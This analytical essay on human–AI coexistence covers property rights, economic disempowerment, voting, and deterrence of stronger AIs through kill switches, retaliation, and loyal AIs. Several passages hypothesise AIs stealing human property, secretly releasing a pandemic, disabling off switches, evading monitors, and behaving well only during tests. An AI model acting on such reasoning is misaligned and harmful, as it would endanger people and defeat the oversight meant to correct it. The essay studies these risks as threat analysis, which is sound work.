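A convention of respecting human property can break down even if most AIs want to keep it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property, and that one theft would give the others less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would steal is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 per cent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police one another, because each has an interest in stopping the first theft.

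Property law helps against an isolated thief. It doesn't help if the thieves include the police, or if whoever holds power changes the law first, as Henry VIII did when he closed the monasteries with Acts of Parliament. A commitment to protect the weak lasts only while its supporters hold most of the power, and they would have to keep supporting it even when humans had no power.

Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He predicts that AIs won't join together to take everything from humans, but he still expects some wars and revolutions in which particular groups lose property.

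### How humans could be priced out

People could lose access to what they need without any theft, because machines could pay more for it. Moravec predicted this in the 1990s. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the danger. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

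Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop making things for people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American output today, so most businesses have to serve human customers directly or indirectly. If humans accounted for a fraction of 1 per cent of spending, running a grain port or a water system for them might no longer be profitable.

Whether a family could live on its savings depends on the gap between what those savings earn and how fast the cost of living rises:

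wealth needed = first year's costs / (return on wealth − growth rate of costs)

Suppose a family's housing, food and energy cost $20,000 in the first year, and its investments return 20 per cent a year after tax. If land and energy stay scarce, their cost might rise about as fast as the economy grows. A fully automated economy would grow at roughly the return on capital multiplied by the share of returns that owners reinvest.

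| Share of returns that owners reinvest | Yearly rise in the cost of necessities | Wealth the family needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $100,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $200,000 |
| 90% | 18% | $1 million |
| 97.5% | 19.5% | $4 million |
| 100% | 20% | No amount is enough |

Fast growth by itself does little harm to a family with investments, because those investments grow too. The family gets into trouble if machine companies reinvest almost everything they earn, which no family can do.

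Even 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times as large as today's would give people ten times their present income. Manufactured goods, medicine and entertainment might be very cheap. But if the price of land also rose a thousandfold, that income would rent only a hundredth as much land as people's income does today. People could buy as much land and energy as they do now only if those prices rose no more than tenfold.

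Hanson's retirement plan therefore requires human wealth, after taxes and spending, to grow at least as fast as the price of necessities. Assadi's plan requires this too, since secure property rights won't feed people who own too little to buy food. Absolute disempowerment requires these prices to grow faster than human wealth for long enough to exhaust it. Relative disempowerment could happen in either case, because people can lose control of an economy even if they can afford everything they want.

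New technology could hold prices down for a while. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people now use. After about 12 years, an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of that energy, and solar panels that caught it all would leave none for crops. After that, prices would depend on whether the machine economy slowed down or expanded into space.

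People who already own land are in a better position than renters because they don't have to buy it. A family with a house and a few fields could ignore the machine economy's offers for the property, as long as it could pay the taxes.

### Taxes and votes

A tax on property could force owners to sell without anyone breaking the law. If a family's land rose in value from $500,000 to $50 million, a 1 per cent yearly tax would rise from $5,000 to $500,000. In Bengal the British fixed landlords' tax bills permanently in 1793 and auctioned the estates of those who paid late. Many old families lost their land within two decades, under a law that recognised them as its owners.

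Californian homeowners faced a milder form of this problem in the 1970s, when rising house prices pushed up their property taxes. In 1978 they voted for Proposition 13, which capped the tax at 1 per cent of assessed value and limited how fast that value could rise. They could do this only because their votes counted. Hanson acknowledges that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper. If every copy of an AI had a vote, a company could create a majority by buying enough computers.

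Human votes might lose their force even if AIs couldn't vote. Governments made concessions to their citizens when they needed mass armies, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for taxpayers and officials has a similar effect. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for its army, police and administration would no longer need its citizens as soldiers, taxpayers or officials. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI advice and AI-drafted laws that voters couldn't understand. This wouldn't require a hostile AI, because each company and ministry would have its own reason to replace people with cheaper or faster machines.

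The usual remedy for lost wages is for the state to distribute the income from machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on politics for their income, which would make them more dependent on a government that has less need of them. They give the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens.

Outcomes in oil states have varied widely, however. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a fund for its citizens. In Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s, the ruling family became very rich while most people stayed poor. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government does not depend on its taxpayers, if they are in place first. But Norway still needs people to run its offices, courts and armed forces,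 so it is only a partial test of whether such institutions would survive in a fully automated state.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their influence.

None of this would be conflict in the sense used here, since the losing side would never fight. But people who saw their share shrinking might try to stop it while they still controlled governments and armies, for example by passing a law to confiscate AIs' property. By Assadi's reasoning, AIs would learn from this that legal ownership doesn't protect an unpopular minority, and humans would later want them to believe that it does.

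### Would AIs have any reason to harm people?

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about coexistence. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* starts with AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to take over. Like Salib and Goldstein, he thinks legal rights would give such AIs a better option than hiding their goals or escaping. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them, whereas stealing them might get it shut down. Barnett also wants to keep some controls and doesn't propose granting every right an AI asks for.

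A critic in the discussion of the essay replied that AIs would look for ways around whatever limits the law set. An AI allowed to own property might still gain from secretly releasing a pandemic, since it can't get sick. In the critic's example, the AI expects the pandemic to double its wealth and has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, releasing the pandemic leaves it with 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Property rights give such AIs something to lose, but the police would still have to catch them more than half the time to make the crime unprofitable.

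Barnett answers that humans could retaliate while they still controlled the physical world, and that after that, AIs would gain little by attacking them. He compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who are easy to harm but almost never stand in anyone's way. He expects most people to have a comfortable retirement, with some upgrading themselves to keep up. His argument is a good reply to the idea that AIs would kill humans to remove a rival. It answers Mohseni's point that AIs could still outbid people only if land and energy stay cheap enough for people to keep what they need.

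Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land, usually to people who wanted it for something else. Botswana's government moved most of the San out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, although the San threatened nobody's power. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had wrongly deprived them of their land, and some went back. They waited until 2011 for an appeal court to confirm that they could use a borehole for water. The law helped the San, but slowly, and only because the government largely obeyed judges it could have ignored.

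## Could humans deter stronger AIs?

People who can't rely on a stronger side to obey the law may still be safe if they can deter it, which means persuading it that attacking isn't worthwhile. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, as a vault does for a bank robbery. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeded, just as a thief can be sent to prison after spending the stolen money.

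Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds and G what the attacker would gain from it. Let c be the chance that the victim carries out its threat, and H the harm this would do to the attacker. An attack pays if

p × G > c × H

Denial lowers an attacker's chance of success, while punishment makes retaliation more likely or more harmful. Suppose an AI side would gain 100 from a successful attack and has an 80 per cent chance of success, but there is a 50 per cent chance that humans would inflict harm worth 100. Its average gain from attacking would be 80 and its average loss 50, so it would attack. If better defences cut its chance of success to 40 per cent, its average gain would fall to 40 and it would hold back. But defences can't deter an attacker that loses nothing by failing, because even a small chance of success would make an attack worth trying.

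A threat can fail for other reasons too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists four requirements for a threat to deter, drawn from Thomas Schelling. The threat must be clear and affect something the other side values, and the other side must believe both that the threat is real and that complying will spare it from punishment. An AI that expects its developers to delete it however it behaves wouldn't believe that complying will spare it.

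### Stopping an attack before it succeeds

Denial is the main protection people have today, because they own the buildings and power supplies that AIs depend on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

The timing of a shutdown may matter more than the off switch itself. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

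An effective off switch also gives an AI more reason to get rid of it. Mohseni models this for people who value control so much that no extra wealth could make up for losing all of it. If the AI has all the bargaining power, they end up better off than before AI only if

α ≥ rg / (rg + w)

Here α is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, r is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, g is the value the AI gets from its own goal, and w is the weight people put on control. If g is 0.8 and w is 0.5, α must be at least 0.14 for the AI to tolerate the switch when r is 10 per cent, and at least 0.59 when r is 90 per cent. An AI that cares little about people might therefore tolerate a switch only if it hardly works.

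### How North Korea deters the United States

The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and the United States would almost certainly win a war between them. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and by 2017 it was testing missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. Outside analysts estimate that it has about 50 warheads, compared with several thousand for the United States.

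A poor state can deter a rich one by threatening more harm than the rich state expects to gain from attacking. It can do this without matching the rich state's strength because destroying a city takes far less wealth than building or defending it. The New York metropolitan area produces about 8 per cent of American output. If an invasion of North Korea carried even a 5 per cent chance of losing New York, the expected loss would be 0.4 per cent of American output, not counting deaths. North Korea's whole economy is equal to about 0.1 per cent of American output.

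North Korea's threat to use nuclear weapons if invaded is believable because its leader would have little left to lose. The threat would be much less believable as a response to something smaller, such as the economic sanctions North Korea has faced for years despite having nuclear weapons.

Factors other than nuclear weapons may explain North Korea's survival. In 1994, when it had at most one or two nuclear weapons, the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. American planners estimated that a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, and the United States and North Korea negotiated instead. North Korea also has a defence treaty with China. Libya had no such treaty and couldn't threaten casualties on that scale. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support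 overthrew him in 2011.

AIs could also be harder to deter than the United States is in this example. They might want the land and energy that people use, whereas the United States has little use for North Korea's land. They might also be able to copy themselves to other sites before a crisis begins, whereas the United States can't protect its cities that way.

### How much damage would be enough?

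Mohseni works out how much harm humans must be able to do to an AI that neither needs nor cares about them. κ is what the AI would produce with all resources, and γ is the fraction of κ it would lose if bargaining failed.

1. If the AI leaves humans a share x of all resources, it produces κ(1 − x).
2. If bargaining fails, it takes everything but suffers the damage, so it produces κ(1 − γ).
3. It therefore prefers a deal only if x is less than γ.
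4. Humans live better than they did before AI only if x is greater than x_h, the share that restores their old standard of living.
5. Both conditions can hold only if γ is greater than x_h.

Suppose humans need 10 per cent of all resources, and the AI could produce 100 units using all of them. If humans could do 20 units of damage in a war, the AI would do better to leave them up to 20 per cent of the resources than to fight. The next table shows how this example changes as the AI's output grows tenfold.

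| | AI output | Damage humans can do | Damage as a share of output | Share humans need | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Damage stays fixed | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10% | No |
| Damage grows with exposed data centres and power plants | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Damage stays fixed, but resources become ten times as productive in human hands | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1% | Yes |

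Deterrence could therefore survive rapid growth if the AI side's new wealth were as easy to damage as its old wealth, or if people came to need a much smaller share. The case in the last row is less likely for farmland or energy than for manufactured goods.

Even if humans can't do enough damage to secure the share they need to live as well as they did before AI, they may still get something. In the second row, the AI would do better to leave them up to 2 per cent than to fight, though 2 per cent is only a fifth of the share they need. The threat is greater if the AI still depends on human work. If it would lose 5 per cent of its output without human help, and humans could destroy another 6 per cent, it would give up as much as 11 per cent to avoid both losses.

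The AI must also believe the threat. If it thinks humans are only 40 per cent likely to carry out a threat to destroy 20 per cent of output, the expected damage is 8 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent needed to deter it.

A patient AI might care much less about damage than the immediate loss of output would suggest. Suppose its economy doubles every year until it reaches some fixed limit. Losing half its machines would then set it back by one year. If each year of delay reduces the value the AI places on its future by 1 per cent, it would lose only about 1 per cent of that value, whereas leaving humans 10 per cent of all resources forever would lose it about 10 per cent. Human threats would therefore be most effective if the AI cared mainly about the near future or if the damage were very hard to repair.

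Human weapons also improve slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They worry mainly that a rival state could use AI to find a way to block an American response, and they propose preparing many different kinds of response. AIs fighting humans could look for the same weaknesses. If the AIs' economy doubled every year, it would grow about 2,000-fold in the 11 years it takes to build that submarine.

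### What each side could lose

AIs depend on infrastructure that is easy to find and hard to replace. Five companies held most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and fast network connections. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips.

An AI model is a file, so copies can survive the loss of any one building, but a copy produces nothing without chips to run it. Copying therefore protects an AI's existence better than its output. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would lose a great deal if its data centres were destroyed, even if many copies survived. An AI that only wanted one copy of itself to exist would be almost impossible to threaten, but it would have little reason to want what humans own.

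Dispersing hardware would also protect output. In the example above, an AI facing damage worth 20 per cent of its output might leave humans 10 per cent and keep 90. If it could use 5 per cent of its output for scattered sites and spare parts, and so reduce the possible damage to 2 per cent, it could offer humans only 2 per cent and keep 93. Unlike trade, which gives an AI a reason to keep its partner healthy, punishment gives it a reason to escape the threat. Humans might see the new sites as preparation for war and strike before the sites were finished.

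People are vulnerable in ways that AIs aren't, because people can't make backup copies of themselves, need food and clean water every day, and catch diseases. *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 report by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, describes ten exercises with 119 participants that simulated a global pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. In the scenario, the virus escaped by accident, so the pandemic didn't depend on an AI trying to harm anyone.

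Human extinction would be much harder to cause than a pandemic, and *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) argues that it would be harder than many people believe. But deterrence by punishment requires more than survivors. They must be organised and still able to communicate, agree that an attack has happened and strike back. An AI side that destroyed those abilities could remove the threat of retaliation while leaving most people alive.

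### Would humans carry out the threat?

People depend on the same electricity and networks as AIs, so shutting down that infrastructure would also hurt hospitals, farms and water supplies. In another paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer assesses three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He worries that a drastic response could harm people's ability to keep fighting more than the AI's. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has already spread around the world. Governments would need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and preventing one matters most.

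Vermeer's conclusions are about a very bad case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. He leaves out local measures and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Even so, an AI is unlikely to fear a response that would mostly hurt the people who ordered it.

The harm people would do to themselves by retaliating also limits what the threat can protect. Suppose they have resources worth 100, and retaliation would leave them with 30. If the AI side tried to take everything, they would retaliate. If it took only 10, most would keep the remaining 90 rather than retaliate and be left with 30. The AI side could then take another 10, and continue until people had only 30 left. Schelling called this "salami tactics". A threat to retaliate is therefore more believable against attempted extermination than against a gradual loss of land or political power.

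Governments could make retaliation more certain by removing the choice not to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, designed to let surviving officers launch its missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A similar threat against AIs would have to rely on sensor data and communications that AIs might be able to fake. It would also risk starting a war by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

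People would also need to know whom to punish. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played a committee of senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI had caused the attack, it had spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their priorities were faster analysis of cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. More resilient infrastructure would reduce both the damage from an attack and the harm people would do to themselves by responding.

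Generous and colleagues go further and argue that retaliation can't coerce a powerful AI outside human control, because such an AI is unlikely to have the incentives that deterrence relies on. This seems too strong. An AI that can plan a war can also weigh the losses from one, and if it wants more computing power, it has a reason to avoid losing what it has. Their better argument is that once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may do it little harm. Deterrence would then fail even if the AI understood the threat perfectly.

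They add that developers currently train AIs on published plans for detecting and stopping hostile AIs, which they compare to giving an enemy the war plans. But a threat can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it, so governments would have to reveal that they could respond without revealing exactly how.

### AIs on the human side

Loyal AIs could keep human deterrence from weakening as machine output grows. If loyal and hostile AIs both doubled in strength every year, the balance between them would stay the same.

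How many AIs would have to be loyal depends on how strong humans would be without their help. Suppose every disloyal AI fights against humans, and each side's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's contest success function with a decisiveness of 2.

| Strength of human forces compared with all AIs | Loyal share of AI capacity for an even chance | Loyal share for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 25% | 62.5% |
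| A tenth as strong | 45% | 72.5% |
| Negligible | 50% | 75% |

Humans would need a smaller share of AIs on their side if many AIs stayed neutral. If human forces were negligible and half of all AI capacity stayed neutral, humans would have an even chance with a quarter of all AI capacity on their side. They would need a larger share if attacking were easier than defending. If each unit of hostile capacity could match two units of loyal capacity, humans would need two-thirds of all AI capacity on their side to have an even chance. These calculations are of little use for weapons that a few attackers can use against everyone. For example, a loyal majority might still fail to stop one hostile AI from releasing a disease.

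It is harder to work out which AIs are loyal than how many loyal AIs humans need. If an AI betrays no one in 3,000 independent tests, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that its chance of betraying people in a similar situation is below 0.1 per cent. But a real opportunity to join a successful revolt might not resemble any of the tests, and an AI that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Running the same test on a million identical copies would add almost no evidence, because the copies would share any hidden fault.

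Relying on several models sometimes reduces this danger. Suppose five unrelated models each provide a fifth of all AI capacity, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being loyal.

- If humans need at least half of all capacity, three loyal models are enough, and the chance of having them is 94 per cent. Relying on one model for everything would give only an 80 per cent chance.
- If humans need three-quarters of all capacity, at least four models must be loyal, and the chance falls to 74 per cent. A single model would then be the better bet.

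Models from different companies are also less independent than this assumes, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

A loyal majority could shrink even if no AI changed sides. Suppose hostile AIs reinvest everything and double in strength each year, while loyal AIs spend a tenth of their returns on people and grow by 90 per cent. If loyal AIs started with 75 per cent of all capacity, they would lose their majority after about 21 years. Mohseni finds a related problem among AIs that all care about people to some degree. Each gift to humans also satisfies every other AI that cares about them, so each AI would prefer that the others do the giving. For this reason he rejects the suggestion that one well-aligned AI would be enough. Loyal AIs could avoid being outgrown by finding and restraining hostile ones while they still had a large majority.

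Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch. Humans are the obvious choice, but they may be too slow or too easily fooled to monitor advanced AIs alone. Simpler AIs that people understand better could help, as long as more capable systems couldn't deceive them. If humans can't check the monitors either, human safety depends on whether the monitors are aligned.

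### When two states are the opponents

Much of the recent debate about AI and deterrence concerns human governments racing to build powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop governments from starting dangerous projects.

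*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether that threat could work. The proposed responses range from denial, meaning small, covert attacks to stop an AI project, to punishment, meaning broader attacks on things unrelated to AI. The paper also points out that nobody can say clearly what a state would gain from superintelligence. Without a figure for G in the formula above, it is hard to know how severe a threat must be. A government might accept far greater losses if it expected to rule the world than if it expected a modest economic advantage.

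*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would be better for every state than racing. It warns that a state might start a preventive war if it believed a rival's AGI would bring decisive superiority. It lists this risk separately from a takeover by misaligned AGI because the two rest on different assumptions.

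Deterring a government from building a powerful AI would be no evidence that humans could deter an AI already pursuing its own goals. A government threatened with sabotage has cities, citizens and an economy to protect, and its rivals have long experience of judging what it fears. The AI is also still an unfinished project, which the government might give up. Deterring the government might, however, give researchers more time to align AIs before anyone built one that powerful.

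Preparing for a conflict between states could also make AIs harder to deter later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces. Resilience would leave a rival with less to gain from sabotage, which might make an attack less likely. But if AIs took control of data centres that could withstand a foreign attack, humans could threaten to do less damage to them.
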